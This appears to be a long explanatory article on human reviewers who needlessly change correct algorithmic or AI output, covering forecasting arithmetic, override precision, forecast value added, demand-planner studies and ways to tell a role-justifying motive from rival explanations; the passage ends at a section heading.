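# Human reviewers who change AI output to justify their role

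## What a needless intervention is and how to detect one

Many organisations let an algorithm or an AI system do work that a person then checks. A planner looks over a sales forecast from a statistical model, a translator corrects a machine's draft, and a judge reads a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. This arrangement is usually called a human-in-the-loop pipeline. The reviewer is the person who checks the output and may change it. An intervention is any change the reviewer makes or demands, such as an edit to a sentence, an adjustment to a number or a request for rework. An override is an intervention that replaces the system's decision with the reviewer's own.

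Reviewers sometimes change output that was already right. One suspected reason is that reviewers who approve everything seem to contribute nothing, so they make changes to have something to show. This suspicion combines the claims that the changes are needless, that they do harm, and that the wish to justify a role causes them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because reviewers can make needless changes that do almost no harm, or very harmful ones in good faith.

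### The reviewer's place in the pipeline

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by asking what happens if the person does nothing. When a person is in the loop, the process yields no decision without their contribution, and a mandatory sign-off counts as a contribution even if it has become routine. When a person is on the loop, the system runs by default, and the person can stop it or change its output. In either position, the reviewer should leave a good output alone, which produces no visible work. Baum and Laux note that watching without intervening still has value, because the reviewer would have stopped a defective output. But a manager who sees only the finished work cannot tell whether the reviewer checked it and found no fault or never looked.

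Organisations have people review AI output for several reasons, most plainly because systems make mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud and begin garnishing their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a person had reviewed. The law can also require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for the reviewer, several of which have little to do with accuracy. A reviewer may be there to slow decisions down, to give reasons for them, to take the blame when something goes wrong or, in the "warm body" role, so that a human keeps a job. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) adds a less flattering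 reason, which is that the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe whether or not the human achieves anything.

An intervention is needless if it does not improve the result, judged by the purpose of the task. If the purpose is accuracy, a change that leaves the answer no more accurate is needless, but the same change may be useful if the organisation wants a slower decision or a fuller explanation. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", a test that a reviewer can fail despite being present, busy and well-meaning.

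The opposite failure is over-reliance, in which the reviewer accepts output they should have corrected. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong, and that users who face one approval prompt after another stop paying close attention. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes both failures, contrasting "executors", who monitor the machine too little, with sceptics, who reject more of its output after every mistake they think they see. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the ideal as intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting the rest, and warn that oversight can itself introduce errors.

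### When an adjustment to a number helps

In forecasting, adjusting a statistical model's output is the most frequent way in which practitioners use their judgement, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020). It is also the case in which the arithmetic is cleanest. Let e be the system's error, meaning the true value minus the forecast, and let a be the reviewer's adjustment. After the adjustment the error is e − a. A common yardstick is mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, which penalises large misses heavily. Writing E[ ] for an average over many forecasts,

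E[(e − a)²] = E[e²] − 2E[ae] + E[a²].

The adjustment therefore changes mean squared error by E[a²] − 2E[ae]. The term E[a²] increases mean squared error whichever way the reviewer moves the forecast. Subtracting 2E[ae] reduces it only if the adjustments tend to point the same way as the errors.

If the adjustments bear no relation to the errors, E[ae] is zero and the adjustments only increase the mean squared error. Suppose every forecast misses by 20 units, some too high and some too low, so that the mean squared error is 400. The reviewer moves each forecast up or down by 5 units at random. Half of these adjustments cut the miss to 15, a squared error of 225, and the other half increase it to 25, a squared error of 625. The mean squared error rises by 25, to 425. This damage is hard to notice because the root mean squared error grows only from 20 to about 20.6, and half of the individual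 adjustments look like improvements.

To break even with 5-unit tweaks, the reviewer has to pick the right direction about 56% of the time. With 10-unit tweaks, it takes 62.5%. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026), a study of stock-return forecasts, gives the general rule that the correlation between adjustment and error (taken around zero) must exceed half the ratio of the adjustment's size to the error's size. For a tweak of 5 against an error of 20, the threshold is 0.125. The revisions in that study came from swapping one version of a forecasting model for another with a different training date. They were 27% to 37% of the size of the remaining error, so they needed correlations between 0.137 and 0.186 to break even. The actual correlations ran from −0.014 to 0.041.

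Two kinds of reviewer can beat the threshold. One has noticed a steady bias. If the forecasts are always 10 units too low, for example, adding 10 to each removes the error without any insight into particular cases. The other has private information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks, such as a promotion that starts next week. The OTexts textbook chapter *Judgmental adjustments* advises forecasters to adjust only when they have important information of this kind, and says that practitioners "adjust much more often than they should".

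An adjustment can also turn out to be needless even though it was sensible when the reviewer made it. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes an AI system that adjusts another model's forecasts, and the failures it analyzes include adjustments that moved a nearly perfect forecast away from the truth. Similar earlier periods had supported those adjustments, and nothing available at the time showed that this period would differ. A single bad intervention may only be bad luck, so a fair assessment has to average over many.

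### Yes-or-no decisions

Often the reviewer can only accept a decision or reverse it. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. The reviewer overrides 60 decisions, correcting 20 mistakes but making 40 correct decisions wrong. That leaves 950 + 20 − 40 = 930 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93% even though the reviewer caught 20 of the system's 50 errors. A summary for management could truthfully list 20 mistakes prevented. The reviewer also missed the other 30 errors, and so both over-relied on the system and overrode it needlessly in the same batch.

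Override precision is the share of overridden items that the system got wrong, here 20 out of 60, or 33%. With two possible answers and equally serious errors, overriding helps only when precision is above 50%. With more than two answers the threshold is higher, because a reviewer who rightly rejects the system's answer may replace it with another wrong one. If the reviewer finds the right replacement 80% of the time, the threshold is about 56%.

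Errors are seldom equally harmful, and the difference greatly changes how precise a reviewer's overrides must be. Let L be the harm from leaving a wrong decision in place and S the harm from spoiling a right one. Overriding does more good than harm when precision exceeds S/(S + L). If an uncaught error is five times as harmful as a spoiled decision, the threshold drops to about 17% and the reviewer above is doing useful work, because the 20 catches prevent 100 units of harm and the 40 spoiled decisions add 40. The threshold also depends on the direction of the override. In a fraud check where a missed fraud is nine times as harmful as a false accusation, changing "clear" to "suspect" is worthwhile at any precision above 10%, while changing "suspect" to "clear" needs more than 90%. A single precision figure for both directions can hide a pattern of bad overrides in one of them.

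A better system makes a given precision harder to reach. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the catching of AI errors as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their threshold for acting. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the best threshold as a function of sensitivity, the costs and how common the thing to be detected is. That last quantity shrinks as systems improve. The reviewer in the example overrode 40% of the wrong decisions and 4.2% of the right ones. If both rates stay fixed and only the system changes, the results per 1,000 decisions are these:

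| System's accuracy alone | Errors repaired | Right decisions spoiled | Override precision | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 34 | 70% | 84.6% |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 51% | 90.2% |
| 95% | 20 | 40 | 33% | 93.0% |
| 99% | 4 | 42 | 9% | 95.2% |

This reviewer improves any system that is less than about 90.5% accurate and harms any that is better. To reach 50% precision on the 99% system while still catching 40% of its errors, they would have to overturn correct decisions at a tenth of their former rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare faults disproportionately, so in practice the catch rate would probably drop as well. A reviewer who learned the job on a weak system can therefore start to do harm after an upgrade without any change in conduct or motive.

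### Why an intervention rate proves nothing by itself

The intervention rate is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer changes. Anyone with a log of edits can calculate it, which makes it a tempting measure of what review achieves. For their survey *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) used a large language model (LLM) to extract findings from 577 papers on the heat that human activity releases in cities. The team then reviewed the extracted sections and could endorse, modify or reject each one. Of 959 such decisions, 627 (65%) were "modify" or "reject", which Li and colleagues offer as a sign that human review had a substantial cumulative impact.

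It may well have had one, but we can't tell from the 65%, which doesn't compare the entries before and after the change with an independent answer and counts a small amendment the same as the correction of a serious mistake. The team also tightened its definition of acceptable evidence several times as its ideas developed and had the LLM extract the material again, so an entry could follow one week's instructions and fail a later week's. Li and colleagues are open about this and regard it as a main benefit of review, because the team used what reviewers noticed to improve the instructions. But some of the 65% may reflect the system's errors and some the team's change of mind, in unknown proportions.

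Low correction rates are just as hard to interpret. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve code written by LLMs, the author checked an LLM's screening and data extraction, overturning 11 of its 644 inclusions (1.7%) and correcting 4 of 920 extracted rows. A second coder, who could not see the LLM's decisions, agreed with it less often than those few corrections would suggest, on only 80% of a sample of full-text eligibility decisions and 86% of a sample of extracted fields. The gap may come partly from the second coder's mistakes or fair differences of judgement, and partly from errors that the author let pass.

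Reviewers who override at the same rate can differ in skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who can override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, but both groups overrode it at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants.

An organisation can detect a needless intervention by comparing the reviewer's result with the one the system's output would have given. It has to keep the original output, and then either have someone judge both versions without knowing which is which or mix in items whose right answer it already knows. It also has to sample the items reviewers accepted, or it will miss over-reliance on the system. Sometimes the outcome can't be observed. For example, nobody can know whether a detained defendant would have misbehaved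 after release. Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the near-random assignment of defendants to judges to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's own release rate. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge who prefers to release fewer people may weigh the two errors, releasing someone who misbehaves and detaining someone who wouldn't have, differently from the algorithm, which is not the same as predicting badly.

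The system alone is also the right baseline for judging human review. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in judicial decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Comparing them only with unaided people would have shown just the improvement.

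### Telling the motive from its rivals

Suppose the comparison shows that a reviewer's changes are needless. The cause is still open. The role-justifying motive is the wish to be seen, by others or by oneself, as adding something to the work. Where other people are the audience, it is one of the image concerns, which are concerns about how one's choices look, apart from whether they are correct. The forecasting textbook describes the inward version, in which forecasters who adjust "feel that they have contributed to and completed the forecasts". At least five other explanations would produce the same needless changes:

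- Mistaken belief in private information: the reviewer acts on knowledge that the system already has, or that has no bearing on the result.
- Overconfidence: the reviewer gives their own judgement more weight than its record deserves, sometimes under an illusion of control, the feeling that handling a result improves it.
- Distrust of algorithms: the reviewer discounts an output because a machine produced it.
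- Unequal blame: superiors punish one kind of error more than the other, and the reviewer leans towards the safer kind.
- A drifting standard: the reviewer's idea of a correct answer shifts during the work, so that output which would have passed on Monday fails on Friday.

The first two have experimental support. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to blend their own estimate with the algorithm's in a constant proportion, whether or not they knew anything the algorithm didn't, and this raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists give an AI's information too little weight relative to their own, according to the working paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

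Distrust of algorithms has to be established in each setting, because the evidence on it is mixed. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that people tolerate an algorithm's small mistakes less than a human's larger ones, while Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that judges worry less about being blamed for a mistake when they can point to the algorithm.

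The most direct way to isolate the role-justifying motive is to vary only whether an evaluator sees what reviewers changed, keeping the items, information, written standard and pay for accuracy the same. Reviewers who intervene because of mistaken beliefs or overconfidence should make the same changes in private as in public. If needless interventions become more common under observation, reviewers are responding to concerns about their image, though the reason could still be fear of blame. Reviewers who fear blame will lean towards the error that is punished less, so their interventions should reverse direction when the organisation reverses the penalties. Reviewers who want to show a contribution have less reason to care about direction and more reason to pick changes that others will notice.

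Other tests each address one rival explanation. Experimenters can ask reviewers to bet privately on each change, which people who believe in their changes should be willing to do. They can present the same output as a colleague's work. Distrust of algorithms predicts fewer changes in that case, whereas a reviewer with a role to justify has as much reason to alter a colleague's good work as a machine's. They can show reviewers which inputs the system used. In the demand experiments, this disclosure cut prediction error by 25%, which is consistent with some of the error having come from people not knowing what information they had that the algorithm lacked. Experimenters can also quietly repeat early items near the end, since a reviewer who reverses their earlier verdicts has probably drifted.

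Field data seldom allow such control, and their patterns are weaker evidence of motive. A reviewer who responds to faults should intervene less often as the system improves, while one who needs to justify their role might keep intervening at the same rate. But habit would also keep the rate steady, as would blending two estimates in a constant proportion. The needlessness of an intervention is even weaker evidence on its own, because the JudgeCast software also made needless adjustments and had no role to justify.

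Reviewers' wish to justify their role to themselves is the hardest form of the motive to test, because it remains even when they work unobserved. One experiment would let some reviewers contribute in another way first, such as by choosing the system's inputs, and then check whether they make fewer needless edits than the others.

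## Demand planners who adjust statistical forecasts

Demand planners estimate how much of each product a company will sell, so that it knows what to make, buy and ship. Their work suits the study of needless interventions because the software can store its forecast before anyone changes it, and the company learns its actual sales soon afterwards. Researchers can then compare the planner's forecast and the software's with those sales.

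### From the software to the review meeting

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied this process at four companies based in Britain: a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. At the start of each month, or each week at the retailer, software produced a "system forecast" for every stock-keeping unit (SKU), meaning one product in one size and package. The software extrapolated from the item's past sales, typically by exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent sales count most. The forecast did not account for the next month's promotion or a competitor's price cut.

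Planners review the system forecasts for the important products. People from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then meet to consider promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and news from customers, and agree on a final forecast. The planners told the researchers that they aimed for accuracy and that senior managers did not alter the figures afterwards.

The pharmaceutical company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). Planners also have an audience of colleagues at the meetings, so concern about their image could affect their adjustments.

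Fildes and Goodwin report that planners adjusted 75% of forecasts on average. The rate was 91% at the food manufacturer and only about 8% at the retailer, where four forecasters faced more than 26,000 forecasts a week. The 75% cannot be a share of all the forecasts in the study, because planners adjusted only 19% of the 66,068 forecasts in the 2006 working paper. That share is low because the retailer supplied more than four-fifths of the data. Rates at the three manufacturers ran from 61% to 92%, so 75% describes their planners fairly well but not the retailer's.

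### What the adjustments did to accuracy

The study's main yardstick is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the miss as a percentage of actual sales. At the three manufacturers, adjustments lowered it by 3.6 percentage points on average. That modest gain combines a large improvement from downward adjustments with a substantial loss from upward ones, as these figures from the working paper show:

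| Manufacturers' adjustments | Number | Average error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |

Upward adjustments increased the average error but reduced the median error, which means that a minority of very bad adjustments raised the average. Some of these were far too large. Others were wrong-sided, moving the forecast away from eventual sales. If the software predicts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 units to 70. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that eliminating half of the wrong-sided upward adjustments would have improved accuracy by 7 points.

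When planners adjusted upwards in the month after a wrong-sided adjustment, they got the direction wrong again 43% of the time. Such repeats should have been rare if planners had been right about a promotion and wrong only about the month in which it would take effect.

Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which planners may pick up from enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They add that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments, the gain from judgement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. This overstates the benefit of a ban, because the 20 points is an average over only the forecasts that planners lowered, while the 3.6 is an average over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts. Averaged over all of them, the gain with a ban would be about 9 points.

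Planners who fear empty shelves more than surplus stock will also adjust forecasts upwards, even if they aren't optimistic about demand. In a survey of forecasters by Fildes and Goodwin, 64% thought that forecasting too little costs more than forecasting too much, and the pharmaceutical company openly preferred to err on the high side.

Larger adjustments were also more likely to go in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger half of upward adjustments did so, compared with 55% of the smaller half, which is barely better than chance. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin reason that a large change takes nerve, since senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have good information. They suspect that small changes are either hedges based on unreliable information or mere tweaks.

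*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the research, concludes that the smaller adjustments often damaged accuracy. But forbidding them could make forecasts worse. The working paper simulated a rule that cancelled the smallest half of adjustments, and tested it on later data set aside for that purpose. The manufacturers' average error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% where planners had raised the forecast, and from 29.8% to 36.0% where they had lowered it. The rule didn't affect the large mistakes that caused most of the harm, and it cancelled many small downward adjustments that were in the right direction but didn't go far enough.

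The rule was blunt because the median upward adjustment at the manufacturers was 20% of the system forecast, so the "smallest half" included changes that were much more than cosmetic. The more plausible drawback of tiny changes is the time planners spend on them, which Fildes and Goodwin stress.

### The retailer's planners were estimating something else

Upward adjustments by the retailer's planners doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of these adjustments were too large or in the wrong direction. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops should hold, a level that demand had only a small chance of exceeding, rather than expected sales. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, a planner might enter 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. When customers then bought 500, the safety margin counted as a 10% error.

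Such changes were needless for predicting demand, but they may have produced sensible stock levels. Nobody at the retailer could have known whether they did, because the planners had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable or checked whether their adjustments left the shops with too much stock. The planners also called the results "forecasts", which made it easy for other managers to mistake them for expected sales.

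Telling planners to keep the two quantities apart may not be enough. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments on service levels, which are targets for how reliably stock should cover demand. These targets influenced forecasters' predictions even when they were told to give the most likely demand and rewarded for accuracy. In a new experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, the tendency to forecast too much under a high target was stronger during promotions. A log can therefore contain many adjustments that look needless but that planners did not make to seem useful.

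### Calling cards and the illusion of control

There is little direct evidence that planners adjust forecasts to justify their role. Fildes and Goodwin noticed that many of the changes were small and some were tiny, "as if" forecasters sometimes wanted to leave a "calling card" to show that they were still doing their job. Both are experienced observers, but they report no test of this impression.

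Their other evidence is an anecdote from one consultant, who told them that people in review meetings adjust many of the early forecasts, then tire, feel they have done enough to justify holding the meeting, and leave more of the later ones unchanged. Even if the pattern is real, tiredness alone could produce it. The order of the agenda could also produce it, since Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to review their most important products first, and a meeting that does so may have better reasons to change the early forecasts.

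A company could shuffle the agenda to rule out the order of items as the reason planners make fewer changes later in a meeting. To separate tiredness from the wish to justify the meeting, it could tell some groups at the start that planners had already made many changes that morning. If people adjust until they feel they have done enough, those groups should make fewer changes than the others from the first item on, a difference that tiredness would not explain.

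Fildes and Goodwin also describe a rival explanation, the illusion of control. In skilled activities, effort usually brings control, as when practice reduces a musician's mistakes. Adjusting a forecast also feels like a skilled activity, so planners may believe they can predict sales movements that are random. The more they adjust, the more control they feel, which encourages further adjustment. Planners under this illusion sincerely expect to improve the forecast, and would adjust it even if nobody saw them do it.

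The habit of explaining every movement strengthens the illusion. Fildes and Goodwin repeat an example from the writer Nassim Taleb. On the day in 2003 when Saddam Hussein's capture was reported, US Treasury prices rose, then fell half an hour later. A news channel gave the capture as the reason for both. A planner who can attribute last month's dip to customers running down their stocks has a reason to adjust the forecast, even if the dip was random.

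Laboratory experiments favour the explanation that people adjust forecasts because they believe their changes help. The experiments that Fildes and colleagues review in the working paper suggest that people adjust forecasts even when they have no extra information, partly because they see patterns in noise. In one, by Lim and O'Connor, people kept adjusting while a display showed that their changes were making the forecasts less accurate and costing them money. They probably believed that their next change would be better, although some may have valued the feeling of contributing enough to lose money for it.

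Planners at the four companies had little chance to discover such mistakes because their software did not reliably show whether past adjustments had helped. Three of the systems had a space for notes, but planners used it so inconsistently that they could not explain their own earlier changes from it. They also had some reason to distrust the software. At the retailer, repeating the last period's sales gave better forecasts than the system did.

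The mattress maker Tempur-Pedic is a clearer case of change for its own sake, though the company had required the changes. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, reports that Eric Wilson, a manager there, stopped forcing salespeople to adjust every statistical forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner" by improving on the computer's numbers. Gilliland, who worked for the forecasting software company SAS, says this reduced "frivolous" adjustments but gives no figures. Under the old rule, salespeople had to change even good forecasts, whatever their motives, so the story is better evidence of a bad rule than of a wish to look useful.

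### A pooled analysis of six studies

Four companies are a small sample, but *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them in a common framework. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the SKUs. Downward adjustments usually helped, particularly large ones, and upward adjustments again did worse. Results varied greatly between datasets.

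Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting demand. These cues were the current system forecast, the previous forecast error and the previous adjustment, all of which planners normally see on their screens, according to the study's 2023 preprint as quoted in Doherty's *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (2024). They influenced the decision to adjust more than anything outside the recorded data did. Planners who made one adjustment also tended to make another, mostly in the same direction.

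None of the six datasets contained planners' reasons for their adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the numbers. The previous error can be a useful cue if the software forecasts too low month after month, but after a single odd month, planners who respond to it are only reacting to noise. Still, if planners were mainly contributing private information, their adjustments should have been much harder to predict from what was on the screen. That makes planners' mistaken belief that they have private information a good candidate for the cause, along with habit. Planners who adjusted for show might follow the same cues, since they would still have to choose whether to raise or lower the forecast.

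Because planners' errors are so regular, a company can correct for some of them. Fildes and colleagues report that a debiasing procedure improved the adjusted forecasts. A simple procedure uses past records to measure how much of an adjustment usually proves justified. If planners have tended to add 100 units when sales exceeded the system forecast by only 40, the company keeps 40% of each future increase. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (2011) found that models of the error that used only the adjustment as a factor were simple, robust and effective.

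The 2006 working paper had already tested several corrections on its data. A model that reweighted the system forecast and the adjustment cut the manufacturers' average error on upward adjustments from 42.5% to 32.9%. Discarding those adjustments would have given a similar average error (32.3%), though the model had the lower median error. Halving every adjustment helped with upward changes but raised the average error on downward ones from 29.8% to 49.3%, because planners had already been too cautious with them.

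Fildes and colleagues also warn in the working paper that planners who know a formula will revise their adjustments may put in less effort, or exaggerate the adjustments to compensate for the expected revision. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* proposes an alternative called Human-Guided Learning, in which the algorithm uses human judgement to train its model and repeatedly updates the weight given to each. This produced more accurate forecasts than ordinary adjustment in a laboratory experiment and a field study.

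### Economic forecasters who improve on their models

Adjustment has a better record in macroeconomics. In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained two sets of forecasts from each of four prominent forecasters, one produced by the forecaster's model and one published after adjustment. Adjustment made 62% of 841 next-quarter forecasts more accurate, with rates for individual forecasters ranging from 55% to 68%. It also reduced the typical error in 54 of 71 combinations of forecaster and economic variable, so a few large mistakes did not usually cancel out many small gains.

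The pattern across variables suggests that adjustments helped because forecasters had information their models lacked. Adjustments improved 90% of the forecasts of short-term interest rates, which forecasters can look up any day while their models work from quarterly data. They improved only 36% of the forecasts of imports, for which reliable current figures did not yet exist. However, adjustments also helped with corporate profits, even though those data arrive late. The overall share of forecasts improved fell to 57% or 58% for forecasts a year or two ahead, though McNees had few independent outcomes at those distances.

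Even these successful forecasters overdid it. McNees measured each adjustment with the ratio

J = adjustment ÷ (actual outcome − model forecast).

When J is 1, the adjustment exactly cancels the model's error. Between 0 and 1 it is too small but helps, and between 1 and 2 it overshoots but still leaves a smaller error than before. Above 2 it overshoots so far that the forecast gets worse, and below 0 it goes in the wrong direction. The 841 adjustments divided as follows:

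| Value of J | Effect of the adjustment | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Wrong direction, forecast worse | 26% |
| 0 to 1 | Too small, forecast better | 46% |
| 1 to 2 | Too large, forecast better | 17% |
| Above 2 | Far too large, forecast worse | 11% |

In the 54% of cases where J was below 0 or above 1, a smaller adjustment would have been better. McNees also calculated the fixed weight that each forecaster should have given their adjustments to each variable, and in more than half of cases it was less than the full weight they had given. The forecasters had information that their models lacked, and using it improved their forecasts, but they trusted it too much. Reviewers who change too much can therefore still have something to contribute.

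McNees's results also depend on how good the models are. An adjustment can look valuable because the forecaster has good judgment or because the model is poor, and readers can't tell which from the figures.

### Planners and machine-learning forecasts

Planners might add less to a modern machine-learning system than to the basic software in the four-company study. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* summarises a study by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl of 30 million forecasts that an AI provider supplied to a large European grocery retailer. On average, the planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate, partly because the planners were too optimistic, like those at the British manufacturers.

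How much people can add may depend on conditions. In a retail field experiment, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared full automation with two arrangements that gave people more say over machine-learning forecasts. They theorise that accuracy depends critically on how uncertain the prediction is and how far ahead it looks. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that participants improved on an AI system's recommendations for ordering stock. They often departed from its advice just after a jump in demand that the system had not fully taken into account. For a blazer that sold poorly in summer, they ordered less than the system recommended during those months and more as autumn approached.

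The most direct recent evidence on how planners respond to AI comes from *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners at the retailer made larger adjustments to the AI forecasts than to the traditional ones. In the laboratory, the "AI" label had no significant effect by itself, but in both settings people reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI. The researchers think people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

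McKinley and colleagues also found that users made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. This shows that planners respond at least partly to the quality of the forecasts, since those who needed to change a forecast regardless of its quality would have had less reason to cut back. It does not rule out a role-justifying motive, because planners could still make many small changes.

Developers have begun to automate the adjustment itself. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that may revise a forecast only through a limited set of actions, each backed by evidence. *JudgeCast*, the automated adjuster that sometimes worsened nearly perfect forecasts, also moved some forecasts in the wrong direction. It was more likely to do so when current conditions differed only modestly from normal and similar past periods gave mixed signals.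 Human planners also choose the wrong direction more often when they make small adjustments, a pattern Fildes and Goodwin link to unreliable information.

### Forecast value added

Companies can check their own planners with forecast value added (FVA), which Gilliland defines as the change in a performance measure that results from a particular step or person in the forecasting process. The company saves every version of each forecast, including a naive forecast that repeats the last period's sales and serves as a placebo. It then subtracts each version's average error from that of the version before. A positive result means the step improved the forecast.

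Here is an invented example for one product over four weeks, with each percentage error in brackets:

| Week | Actual sales | Naive forecast | Software's forecast | Planner's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 (20%) | 90 (10%) | 96 (4%) |
| 2 | 80 | 100 (25%) | 92 (15%) | 100 (25%) |
| 3 | 100 | 80 (20%) | 88 (12%) | 90 (10%) |
| 4 | 80 | 100 (25%) | 92 (15%) | 100 (25%) |
| Average error | | 22.5% | 13% | 16% |

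The software's FVA is 22.5 − 13 = 9.5 points and the planner's is 13 − 16 = −3 points. The planner can truthfully say that two of the four adjustments improved the forecast, and a manager who compares only the naive and final forecasts will see a gain of 6.5 points and be satisfied. Neither would notice that the company would have done better to use the software's forecast unchanged. Gilliland reports the same pattern at the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, where the statistical forecast gained 5 points over the naive one and manual overrides then lost 2.

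Four weeks are too few to judge a real planner, since luck could easily explain the result. Comparisons between planners can also mislead. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, cautions that companies may give the hardest cases to particular reviewers, and it recommends reporting results by difficulty and by reason for the change instead of simply ranking people.

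Doherty, who works for the supply chain software company Lokad, makes the more basic objection that FVA cannot show that sales rose for the reason the planner gave. In Doherty's view, it therefore records only lucky and unlucky tweaks. FVA does not test reasons, but a planner who is merely lucky should not keep beating the software over hundreds of forecasts. The planner's company has kept the software's forecast, so it knows exactly how much each adjustment changed the error. This comparison is less reliable when the forecast affects sales. For instance, a low forecast can leave shelves empty, which holds down recorded sales and makes the forecast look right.

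Doherty also worries that the measure could encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. In a hypothetical example, a sales team with permission to adjust forecasts makes unnecessary changes to "signal their value", and marketing then feels pressure to do the same. Random adjustments increase squared error on average, so arbitrary changes should lower a team's score over a long record, though some will look like skill over a short one.

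Doherty's strongest point is that a less accurate forecast can cost a business less. Suppose a shop stocks exactly the forecast quantity, loses $8 for every unit it runs short and pays $1 for every unit left over. Sales are equally likely to be 80 or 120. The software's forecast of 100 always misses by 20 units, at an average cost of $90. If a planner raises it to 125, the average miss grows to 25 units, so FVA is negative, but the average cost falls to $25.

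Defenders of FVA have two replies. Gilliland notes that the method works with any performance measure, so a company can calculate it in dollars, which gives the planner in the example a score of plus $65. The second reply follows from Fildes and Goodwin's advice to the retailer to forecast the most likely demand first and allow for the costs of error afterwards. If the shop keeps 100 as its forecast and separately decides to stock 120 units, its average cost falls to $20, a slightly larger saving than the planner's. Other departments also still get an uninflated estimate of sales.

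Judging planners' adjustments by profit can also make them look better. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran a field experiment at a chain that sells spare parts, where merchants could override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm. Allowing overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The experiment also confirmed that better forecast performance does not necessarily raise profit, so a company that scores its planners on accuracy alone may discourage changes that earn it money.

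## Annotators who follow AI less when an evaluator is watching

Sales records can show that a planner's adjustments were needless, but not whether the planner made them for an audience. Two 2025 experiments tested the effect of an audience directly by having people sort blurred images with an AI system's help. In both, people followed the AI's advice less often when someone else would see how often they followed it, and their accuracy fell. A 2024 theoretical model explains why even a worker with no prejudice against algorithms might behave this way.

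### Why an unskilled worker overrides a better algorithm

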